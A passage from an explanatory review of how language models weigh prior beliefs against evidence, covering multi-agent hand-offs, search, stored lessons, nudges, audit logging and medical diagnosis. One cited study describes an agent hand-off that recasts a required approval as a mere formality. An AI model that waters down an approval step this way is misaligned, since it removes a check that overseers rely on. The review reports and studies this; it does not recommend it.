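Other studies have found the opposite of what Akke and colleagues observed. They report that He and colleagues (2025) found entrenchment when models forecast real events or reviewed academic papers. The models reasoned in several rounds without new data, and their estimates drifted further towards their priors. In card-drawing tasks, where background knowledge was useless and each card gave only weak evidence, models overreacted. The biochemical study combined rich background knowledge with weak evidence, and the evidence outweighed the prior. These studies suggest that the prior is most likely to dominate when a model keeps reasoning about a familiar subject without new data, and that even a few new data points can be enough to outweigh it.

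The wording of the prior also matters, especially when a hospital writes a disease rate into its system's instructions. Li and colleagues either instructed models to assume a certain probability or told them that a source had reported it. When asked about the next 100 coin flips, no model revised an instructed probability after seeing flips that contradicted it. Models would usually revise a reported probability, but its weight depended on the question. For Qwen3 8B, the report carried as much weight as 288 flips when the question was about the next 100 flips, but only as much as 10 when it was about the next flip. The prompts also stated that the source had been right 95% or 55% of the time. When asked about the next 100 flips, only Qwen3 32B both gave the less reliable source less weight from the start and abandoned that source's figure once the flips contradicted it.

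New evidence has more influence when it is separated from older evidence in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B responded to 16 new flips under a separate heading but did not respond to the same flips at the end of the existing list. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B also responded much less when the flips were added to the list. Stating the new evidence as totals instead of listing it roughly doubled its effect on stated estimates. A lender that adds this month's defaults to the bottom of a long table may get a different estimate from one that reports them in a separate sentence.

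Models usually give evidence less weight when it is attributed to someone else. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene, a statement about it and one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Some prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and others with "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the first wording moved estimates of the statement's likelihood in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. With the second wording, estimates moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the combinations and about as far in the other two.

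It is reasonable for hearsay to move an estimate less than a stated fact does, but the reduction depended on the model and on whether the evidence was supporting or opposing. With OLMo-2 7B, supporting sentences raised the estimate by 14.4 points when stated as fact and by 4.7 as hearsay, while opposing sentences lowered it by about 26 points either way. With GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay mainly weakened the opposing sentences. Estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often with hearsay, for example in 22% of cases instead of 16% with OLMo-2. Jhang takes this as a sign that hearsay changes the direction of updates as well as their size, though smaller movements also make accidental reversals more likely.

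Jhang makes no claim about how far the estimates should have moved, because the data give only the correct direction. The experiment does show how the answer format can distort a measurement. A model that starts at 100% can't go higher, however strong the new support. When Qwen3 8B was asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of its answers within five points of 0% or 100% fell from 30% to 4%. The average movement also fell, from 18.6 points to 10.7, so the model appeared to hold its beliefs much more firmly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the movement fell only from 25.3 points to 22.8. A tester who changes the answer format to avoid extreme numbers should therefore measure the weight again in the format the deployed system uses.

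## What happens to priors when agents work in many steps

An agentic system answers many questions in a row, and each answer can become an input to the next. A prior can then affect which facts reach the later steps, what the agent looks up, what it remembers for its next task, and how much evidence a second agent's agreement provides. Researchers have directly measured lost facts, skewed searches and misleading memories, but the argument about agreement rests mostly on arithmetic.

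### Hand-offs between steps

Suppose five agents assess the care home where 40 of 200 men aged 80 died within a year, against a national rate of 5.4%. The first agent reads the home's records and passes only its estimate to the second, which adjusts it and passes it on. If every agent keeps 80% of the distance between the number it receives and the national rate, the estimate after $n$ steps is

$$e_n = \mu + 0.8^n\,(x - \mu)$$

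where $x$ is the home's 20% and $\mu$ is the national 5.4%. The five estimates are 17.1%, 14.7%, 12.9%, 11.4% and 10.2%. Only 33% of the original distance is left at the end.

Keeping 80% of the gap between the residents' rate and the national rate is reasonable for the first agent, which combines a prior worth 50 observations with data on 200 residents. Repeating the adjustment is a mistake, because the second agent receives a number that already includes the national rate and mixes that rate in again. By the fifth step, the prior has the influence of about 410 observations instead of 50. If every agent reread the original file, each would make the adjustment once and all five would answer 17.1%.

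The retention rate in this model is invented, and an agent that passed on "40 of 200 died" word for word would lose nothing. Still, the arrangement resembles iterated in-context learning, in which GPT-4's chains took 1 to 11 rounds to converge. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) explains that, under certain assumptions, chains of people who each retell the previous person's version also work as a Gibbs sampler and reveal the tellers' expectations. A pipeline built this way could unintentionally replace the facts of a case with a prior.

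Experiments on chains of language models show that something similar happens to text. An early study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), passed texts from model to model and found that properties such as toxicity and length could drift towards stable values, called attractors. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, using 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. Each step began with a fresh conversation and an instruction to share the important parts of the message with the next agent.

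One text was a 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 marked pieces of information. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the texts barely changed, so a constant loss rate like the one in the care home example doesn't fit. (If 80% survived each step, about 1% would remain after 20 steps.) Survival depended on the kind of information. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. Losing a hedge is especially harmful in a decision system, because the next agent may treat a tentative finding as established and give it too much weight.

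Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different levels of confidence. Their confidence scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all were close to 4.4, much as chains from different starting values converge to one prior. People who read the transmitted texts in these experiments found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts correctly, so a human reviewer at the end of a pipeline may not notice the loss.

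The instruction probably explains part of the result, since asking for the important parts encourages agents to leave out the rest. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that the opposite instruction, to relay a message "as accurately as possible", may make chains look artificially stable. A tester should therefore use the same hand-off instructions as the deployed system.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to prevent the loss. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show, in an unexplained code, how to set its dials. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules.

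All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four, and the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. Most of this loss came from summarizing summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, without longer notes. A new agent that received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents didn't cause the loss. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

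Liu used invented words so that the models couldn't rely on what they learned in training. The experiment therefore measures only the loss of evidence, not drift towards a prior. In a familiar field such as medicine, a model would probably replace the lost evidence with what is typical, but that is an inference.

Hand-offs also lose information in more ordinary software. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coordinating agent delegated coding to other agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had a required detail but never passed it on. Those builds scored 0.18 on average for compliance reviews, against 0.44 for the others. A detail can also reach the next agent and have no effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a hand-off that still mentions a required approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The next agent may have no way to notice the change, because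 one agent's summary becomes the next agent's ground truth, as *Facts Without Rules* (2026) points out about systems in fields such as care coordination and finance.

Researchers have measured the loss of case information and a drift towards a typical level of confidence. These experiments did not track a numerical estimate, such as a patient's risk, as it moved towards a model's prior. A tester can do this with two files that differ in one fact. For example, if one care home had 20 deaths and another had 60, their death rates are 20 percentage points apart. The tester compares the gap between the two estimates after the first step with the gap after the last. Under the 80% rule, the gap would shrink from 16 points to under 7. If it does shrink, the developer should let later steps read the original file, or at least write each summary from that file, although models often weigh a summary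 differently from the record behind it.

### Choosing what to look up

An agent that decides what to look up may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) showed this in *Semantic Bandits* with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only that option's reward. Their version had three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main results, each option's reward never varied, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

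The researchers changed only the names of the options. Some were random strings, some were ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), and some relied on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field. Others used flattering or unflattering adjectives. In the helpful version, the most attractive name belonged to the best option. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options. The score was normalized regret,

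$$\hat{R}_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{\text{best}} - r_t\right)}{T\left(r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{worst}}\right)}$$

where $r_t$ is the expected reward of the option picked on turn $t$. It is 0 for an agent that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst. The table shows the results when the task was to recommend clothes to a user.

| Model | Random names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | General knowledge, helpful | General knowledge, misleading |
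|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15. With random names, Qwen and Gemini matched that score, so they could solve the problem. With misleading ranks, OLMo picked the worst item on almost every turn. The weight of its prior hardly matters here, because an agent that never tries another option gets no evidence to weigh against the prior. Gemini explored much more, but it also did badly when the misleading names drew on general knowledge about clothes.

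Negative rewards (−25, −50 and −75) made the models explore more, even when the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have a prior that rewards will fall within a certain range. An agent might therefore stop searching because its first result is positive, without checking whether other options are better.

Warning the models that names could be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both instructions usually improved the results when the names were misleading and made them worse when the names were helpful, because a good prior reduces the need to search. The effects varied in size. The researchers ran each condition only ten times and did not test realistic deployments. Even so, the method is easy to copy. A tester can replace the names of an agent's databases or search results with neutral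 codes and see whether it still opens the same ones.

An agent also has to decide which question to ask next, and this depends on which possibilities it still considers open. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) studied 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing by asking questions. They found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier replies and became too confident too early. Both problems grew worse as the conversation got longer. Before asking any questions, the models already heavily favored a few candidates, even at high temperatures.

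Their remedy is to have the model generate a varied list of candidates, reject those that conflict with any earlier answer, and treat the rest as equally likely. The program then picks the question with the greatest expected information gain,

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y; x)] - E_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta; x)]\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the reply, $\theta$ is the hidden answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the hidden answer. In the researchers' example of guessing a famous man, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the reply would be hard to predict even if we knew who he was.

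The formula also shows how a confident prior can end an inquiry early. Suppose a test would settle whether a patient has a disease. If the agent's prior is 50%, the test is expected to provide 1 bit of information. If the prior is 95%, the expected information is only 0.29 bits, and an agent that weighs this against the cost of the test may skip it. Skipping it is right if the 95% is accurate. But if the true rate among such patients is 50%, the wrong prior has led the agent to skip a test worth 1 bit, which would have revealed the error.

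On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for its next question, and it more than doubled the rate in more than half of the setups. The gain doesn't measure how much harm the original priors did, because the method changes both the candidates and the choice of question. The check for contradictions relies on the same language model, so it could miss a false belief about a candidate.

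### Lessons from earlier runs

Some agents write down a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. The lesson works as a written prior for a session that has no other memory of the earlier task. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether lessons drawn from bad luck cause later mistakes.

The study used 256 imaginary office tasks, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the central experiment, an agent had used the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about this run, and a new session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. The new session could read the lesson, the log and the result of the previous run.

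If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure should barely affect the choice between tools, because it lowers the success rate only from 90% to 89.7%, still far above the other tool's. Yet across 11 models, the second session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The log and the information about the failure were the same in both conditions. The lesson contained no new observation, so the models had in effect counted the failure twice.

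The lesson's effect was 4 percentage points when the log included a note that failures were independent of each other, and 18 when it did not. Without that note, switching tools isn't clearly wrong, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is now faulty. There was no similar effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck, though Nakayashiki doesn't take this as proof that such lessons are harmless.

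Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed the effect, which reached 35 percentage points in one model. In the other five (three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), the analysis ruled out an average effect of 10 points or more. This comparison was exploratory, unlike the main analysis, which Nakayashiki had fixed before collecting the data.

Two changes to the instructions for writing lessons reduced bad choices. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

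The study measured the effect of one lesson read once, so it doesn't show what happens as lessons accumulate. Lessons might plausibly do more harm over time, because an agent that abandons the better tool stops collecting evidence about it. Every session in the experiment also had an accurate log, and an agent without one couldn't check its lessons against the record.

### When several agents agree

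Developers often have a second agent check the first, or let several agents vote. Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each have an 80% chance of judging a claim correctly, whether or not it is fraudulent, and all three call it fraudulent. Each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the agents' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, and a claim that had a 50% chance of being fraudulent now has a more than 98% chance. If the agents share one prior and always make the same mistakes, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability is 80%.

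In an intermediate case, the agents follow a shared assumption in half of all claims and judge independently in the rest, with the same accuracy in both. The likelihood ratio when all three agree is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.656}{0.104} \approx 6.3$$

which gives a probability of 86%. Adding more agents doesn't help. With ten unanimous agents the ratio falls to about 4.5, because ten independent judges would rarely all agree, so their agreement most likely comes from the shared assumption.

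The experiments above give only indirect evidence of how often different models share a prior. In the bandit study, misleading ranks increased the regret of all three models in all three scenarios, though for Gemini the increase was sometimes tiny. In Nakayashiki's study, six models from six developers made the same kind of error after a chance failure, while five others made it rarely or not at all. A developer can't assume either that two models share a prior or that they don't. The clearest case for concern is several copies of one model with the same prompt, since they differ only by chance.

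A tester can measure the overlap using past cases with known answers. If two agents are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 4%. In the intermediate case above, both would be wrong in 12%. The agents must answer before they see each other's verdicts, because otherwise the second may defer to the first.

### When the surroundings decide

Something other than a prior sometimes drives an agent's choice. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game where players chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to reveal individual prize values first. In some rounds the researchers offered a default basket, suggested one or highlighted a row of the table.

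People chose the basket 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as a default, and 88% when it was. Several models, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, chose it every time it was the default. This did little harm, because the default was usually a good basket. Random suggestions are a better test, since they contain no information about the prizes. When a suggestion came after the player's first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, while many models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time.

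Stronger reasoning models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in any of these comparisons. But this depended on how much they reasoned. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. A company that reduces reasoning to save money may therefore get an agent that is influenced much more by its surroundings.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found large effects in a more realistic setting. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop. Viewing order changed people's choices by about 4 percentage points, and labels such as "best seller" changed them by about 10. For the agents, the effects of order, price, ratings and labels ranged up to more than 90 points. A strong response to price or ratings can be sensible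 when the user has stated no preferences, but viewing order has no bearing on which product is better.

These results make priors harder to audit. An agent that always recommends the first treatment in a list may appear to have a strong prior for that treatment. A tester should move the treatment to another position and remove any labels or highlighting before drawing that conclusion. An agent might also follow a default because it expects defaults to be good. That expectation is itself a prior, but about how people design menus rather than about medicine.

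### What a log must record

An auditor can trace a prior's influence only if the log records what the model read at each step, not just the agent's reasoning text and final answers. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies five points where the software around a model can lose evidence. The software may shorten a tool's result before the model reads it, stop an agent before it finishes, drop older parts of a conversation, fail to pass a finding to the agent that writes the verdict, or save nothing for the next run. A log that stores only the tool's full result would not show that the model read a shortened version.

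| What to record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original file, and the exact text that each step received | Which facts disappeared, and where |
| Every hand-off note, and each step's estimate as a number | Whether estimates move towards a typical value |
| All the options on offer, with their names, order, defaults and highlighting | Whether the agent ignored an option because of its name or position |
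| Each search or question, and the estimate when the agent stopped | Whether a confident prior ended the inquiry early |
| Each lesson the agent read, the run that produced it, and the number of runs behind it | Whether one chance result shaped the decision |
| Each agent's model and prompt, and its answer before it saw the others' | Whether agreement came from separate judgments |

The estimates should come from a separate copy of the conversation, because stating a probability in the middle of a task could alter later decisions, as it did in Yamin and colleagues' experiments.

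Even with a complete log, an auditor can't tell whether a particular item caused a decision without rerunning the step with only that item changed, for example by replacing a lesson with an irrelevant note, or a summary with the original file. The log must therefore also include the model version and sampling settings. The auditor has to run each version of the step many times, because the same prompt can produce different decisions by chance.

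## Medicine: disease frequencies and patient groups

The right prior for a diagnosis depends on the clinic, because a disease that is rare in the general population can be common among a specialist's patients. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of women without it (its specificity). Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having cancer, or about 7.5%.

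At a specialist clinic where 10% of the patients are ill, the same result means a 47% chance.

| Share of patients who are ill | Chance of disease after a positive test | Chance of disease after a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.8/0.1, or 8, in every row. Only the prior changes.

A model can therefore interpret the test correctly and still make a serious mistake. Suppose it recommends treatment whenever the risk exceeds 20%, which is the right threshold if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If it applies the general population's 1% disease rate in the specialist clinic, it calculates a 7.5% risk for everyone who tests positive and recommends treatment for none of them, so 80 ill patients in every 1,000 go untreated despite a positive test. If it applies the clinic's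 10% rate in a general screening programme, it recommends treatment for 107 people in every 1,000, of whom 99 are healthy.

Sensible-looking instructions can cause the first mistake. In one prompt for their medical experiments, Yamin and colleagues told the model to start from the condition's prior probability "in the general population" and update it on the evidence. That suits a screening programme but not a cardiology clinic, whose patients are there because another doctor already suspected heart disease. The right rate can also change over time. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a tool that learned from records of a dengue outbreak and may keep overdiagnosing dengue after the outbreak ends.

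(The table assumes that the test works equally well in all three places. It may not, since many tests detect advanced disease more easily than early disease.)

### Estimates before and after a test

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had answered a survey in 2018 and 2019. The survey described five cases and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case 100 times. The model is now old, but few studies report both the prior and the posterior, and having both lets readers see where an error came from. The table gives median answers for the four realistic cases, in percent.

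| Case | Before: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive test: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3–9 | 8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4 | 3 | 10 | 2–11 | 69 | 70 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 | 26 | 20 | 0–8 | 90 | 80 |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' both before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better in two of the five cases, about equally well in two and worse in one. Its advantage came partly from giving more consistent answers. For the urinary infection, its median prior was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller because the clinicians' answers varied much more.

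Dividing the odds of disease after a positive test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that GPT-4 implicitly used. These figures are rough because they come from medians. For cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, GPT-4's prior was right, but it misjudged the test. Its estimate rose from 3% to 69%, which implies a ratio of about 72, while the correct figures imply 2 or 3. For pneumonia, its prior was about twice as high as it should have been, and its implied ratio was 7.4 instead of 2.6.

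The breast cancer case is the most instructive for an auditor because GPT-4's final answer of 8% was within the correct range despite two errors. Its prior was about four times too high, but its implied ratio was too low, at about 9 instead of 15 or more, so the errors largely cancelled out. A hospital that checked only the final probabilities would have missed both. The errors would no longer cancel out for a patient who had a different test or no test at all.

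The fifth case was a textbook exercise in statistical reasoning, and the correct answer after a positive test was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, but it had trouble choosing which numbers to use in the realistic cases. In the urinary infection case, it also accepted the question's misleading description of the patient as having an infection. Some of the clinicians noticed that the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms.

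Tests on real records have been less encouraging, though they used weaker models. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave Llama3-70B and Mistral-7B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia and 11% had congestive heart failure. The researchers asked the models to state a probability, and also read off the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Neither method ranked ill patients above healthy ones better than chance. A conventional statistical model trained on the same hospital's data did better on all three diagnoses.

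Gao and colleagues report that the models did markedly worse on the less common conditions. For the token probabilities, this is because the models in effect used one prior for every disease. The probability of "yes" was always between 32% and 34%, whatever the patient or the disease. One third is fairly close to the real rate for sepsis, but it is twice the rate for arrhythmia and three times the rate for heart failure.

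Local data help because they contain the local rates. In March 2025, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* reported that conventional models clearly outperformed GPT models on records from two US hospital systems. Adding examples of similar patients to the prompt usually improved the GPT models' results, but the conventional models still did better.

Most of the evidence on more recent models is about their calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy, rather than the disease rates they assume. In June 2026, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models' confidence in their answers to medical questions with how often they were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy but first in calibration, while Gemini 2.5 ranked second and fifth. Larger models in the GPT-5 series were better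 calibrated than smaller ones. But a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may still use the wrong disease rate for a particular clinic.

### When an earlier estimate becomes the prior

Hospital patients need a new assessment every few hours, and a system may include its last estimate in the next prompt. Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, they asked language models for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

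In one experiment, the researchers replaced the earlier estimate with an invented number and left the patient's data unchanged. When they raised that number from 10% to 90%, the new estimate from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose by 26.2 percentage points on average. The rise was almost the same (24.5 points) in a second group of patients, for whom the question was whether they would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

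The right shift was close to zero, because the earlier estimate contained almost no information that was missing from the current prompt. Each prompt summarized the last 24 hours of measurements, which at that stage covered the whole stay in intensive care. The model counted the same evidence twice, as did the chain of agents that each adjusted an estimate towards the national rate.

Including the model's own last estimate also made the new one less accurate than a fresh assessment of the same data in 46% of cases, and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better. In Qwen3-8B, strong signs of deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. An estimate that has risen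 may therefore be slow to fall when the patient recovers.

Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date slightly reduced that assessment's influence but increased the average error. The researchers also tried keeping a revised estimate only when the patient's measurements had clearly changed in the same direction as the estimate. This rule kept 258 of 3,503 revisions (7.4%), and even those were no more accurate on average than fresh assessments. Leaving the old estimate out of the prompt is simpler when the record is complete.

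The study can't show whether the model's base rate was right. Of the 65,366 intensive-care stays that the researchers screened, only 2,025 met the initial criteria for a ventilated case, but ventilated cases made up half of the test group. A model that used the real rate would have appeared to underestimate the risk.

### A separate probability engine

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MoBayes, that keeps the prior entirely outside the language model. The language model only talks to the patient. A conventional program tracks the probabilities, using a table of how common each disease is and how often each symptom occurs with it.

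1. The program starts with the disease rates in its table.
2. The language model turns the patient's opening description into entries such as "fever: yes", each with a level of confidence.
3. The program updates the probability of every disease by Bayes' rule.
4. It chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts that question into words.
5. After at least 12 questions, it names the most probable disease if that disease has passed a set threshold. If none has passed it when the questions run out, the program gives no diagnosis.

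The language model never sees the probabilities. Its main influence is through the confidence level $c$, which weakens the effect of a vague answer:

$$L = c\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{disease}) + (1 - c)$$

If fever occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 10% of patients with another, a clear "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9. An answer of "I think so" gets a confidence of 0.5, which lowers the ratio to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7.

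Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on 50 patients from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic records covering 49 diseases. MoBayes had learned its table from about a million other records in the same collection. With the inexpensive GPT-5.4-nano as its language model, it ranked the correct disease first for 78% of patients. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each used alone, did so for 60%. MoBayes cost 1.4 cents per patient, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4.

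The researchers split the diseases into three groups by how common they are. In a separate comparison, they replaced the real disease rates with equal ones. The table shows the percentage of patients whose first diagnosis was correct.

| System | Common (20 patients) | Medium (17) | Rare (13) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 55 | 71 | 54 | 60 |
| MoBayes, main comparison | 90 | 71 | 69 | 78 |
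| MoBayes, real disease rates, second comparison | 70 | 76 | 62 | 70 |
| MoBayes, equal disease rates, second comparison | 70 | 65 | 77 | 70 |

In Kesmen and colleagues' results, MoBayes fell from 90% on common diseases to 69% on rare ones, while GPT-5.4 working alone scored about the same on both and did best on diseases of intermediate frequency. A score that also accounts for how often each system declined to answer shows a similar pattern, with a larger drop for MoBayes. These results don't support their conclusion that MoBayes performs almost equally well on common and rare diseases while the model alone gets much worse on rare ones. They attribute this claimed difference to how often diseases appear in medical text.

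A second set of tests examines the claim more directly. GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 itself supplied the table for 18 diseases, and the simulated patients were generated from the same model's symptom estimates. On the combined 0-to-100 score, GPT-5.4 alone dropped from 95 on common diseases to 75 on rare ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone from 88 to 79. MoBayes's score did not drop with either table. One would expect this if the language models lean towards common diseases and the separate program does not.

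However, the same tests weaken the paper's main argument that the gains come from the design rather than from better information. Without the million records, MoBayes no longer beat the large models. With the GPT-5.4 table, it got 70% of first diagnoses right, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 alone. With the Gemini table, it got 64% right, compared with 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The design did help GPT-5.4-nano, which got only 52% right by itself. Much of the advantage on DDXPlus therefore seems to have come from data.

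Separating the probabilities also doesn't fully remove the language model's assumptions. Across six language models, 41 of the 83 wrong diagnoses on DDXPlus involved several reported symptoms that were not in the patient's profile. Either the model playing the patient or the one reading the answers invented them. If a model tends to fill in symptoms that usually go together, its implicit prior can still affect the diagnosis, because the added symptoms are treated as evidence.

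### Is ignoring prevalence a gain?

When MoBayes assumed equal disease rates, its accuracy rose by 15 points on rare diseases and fell by 11 on medium-frequency ones, a change of two patients in each group. Chance could easily account for that, since the system's overall accuracy was 78%, 76% and 70% in three comparisons that apparently used the same configuration. The prior also had little room to affect the diagnosis, because the program asked at least 12 questions first. The most common disease in the collection is about 200 times as common as the rarest, but eight answers that are each twice as probable under the rare disease would outweigh that difference.

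Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. A symptom occurs in 20% of patients with the common disease and 80% of those with the rare one, so 180 patients with the common disease and 80 with the rare one have it. A program that uses the real rates always diagnoses the common disease. It is right about 900 patients but misses every rare case. A program that assumes the diseases are equally common diagnoses the rare one whenever the symptom is present. It finds 80 of the 100 rare cases but misdiagnoses 180 patients with the common disease, so its accuracy is 80% rather than 90%.

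That could still be the better policy. If missing the rare disease is more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly diagnosing it, finding 80 cases is worth 180 false alarms. But assuming equal rates also makes the program overstate the risk. It puts the chance that a patient with the symptom has the rare disease at 80%, while the real figure is 80 out of 260, or 31%. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs the real figure. Keeping the real rates and lowering the threshold for further tests is better, because the program can then look for the rare disease without overstating its probability. Ignoring prevalence is only correct where the diseases are about equally common.

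Benchmarks can hide this because many include roughly the same number of patients for each disease. A system that ignores prevalence then looks better than it would in a clinic, and a system with realistic priors looks worse. Before comparing systems, a hospital should reweight the results by the disease rates among its own patients. MoBayes keeps its disease rates in a table that the hospital can read and replace without retraining the language model, which may be its most useful feature.

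### Sound epidemiology or stereotype?

Disease rates differ between groups of patients, and a good prior accounts for this. When Kesmen and colleagues gave their program separate rates for six groups defined by age and sex, its accuracy rose from 70% to 74%. The difference is again only two patients, but it makes sense that more specific rates would help.

A counterfactual test changes only the group in a patient's record and compares the two answers. The correct answers can differ if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a clinic's male patients and 1% of its female patients. After a positive result on the medical test from the beginning of this section, the correct estimates are 47% for a man and 7.5% for a woman. A model that answered 47% for both would pass a counterfactual test that required equal answers, but it would overdiagnose the women.

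The tester should instead calculate how large the difference ought to be. If the evidence has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\text{posterior odds for men}}{\text{posterior odds for women}} = \frac{\text{prior odds for men}}{\text{prior odds for women}}$$

In this example, both sides equal 11. If the odds in a model's answers to many such pairs differ by a factor of about 11, the model is using the epidemiology correctly. A factor of 50 would exaggerate the difference, even though the model is right that the disease is more common in men.

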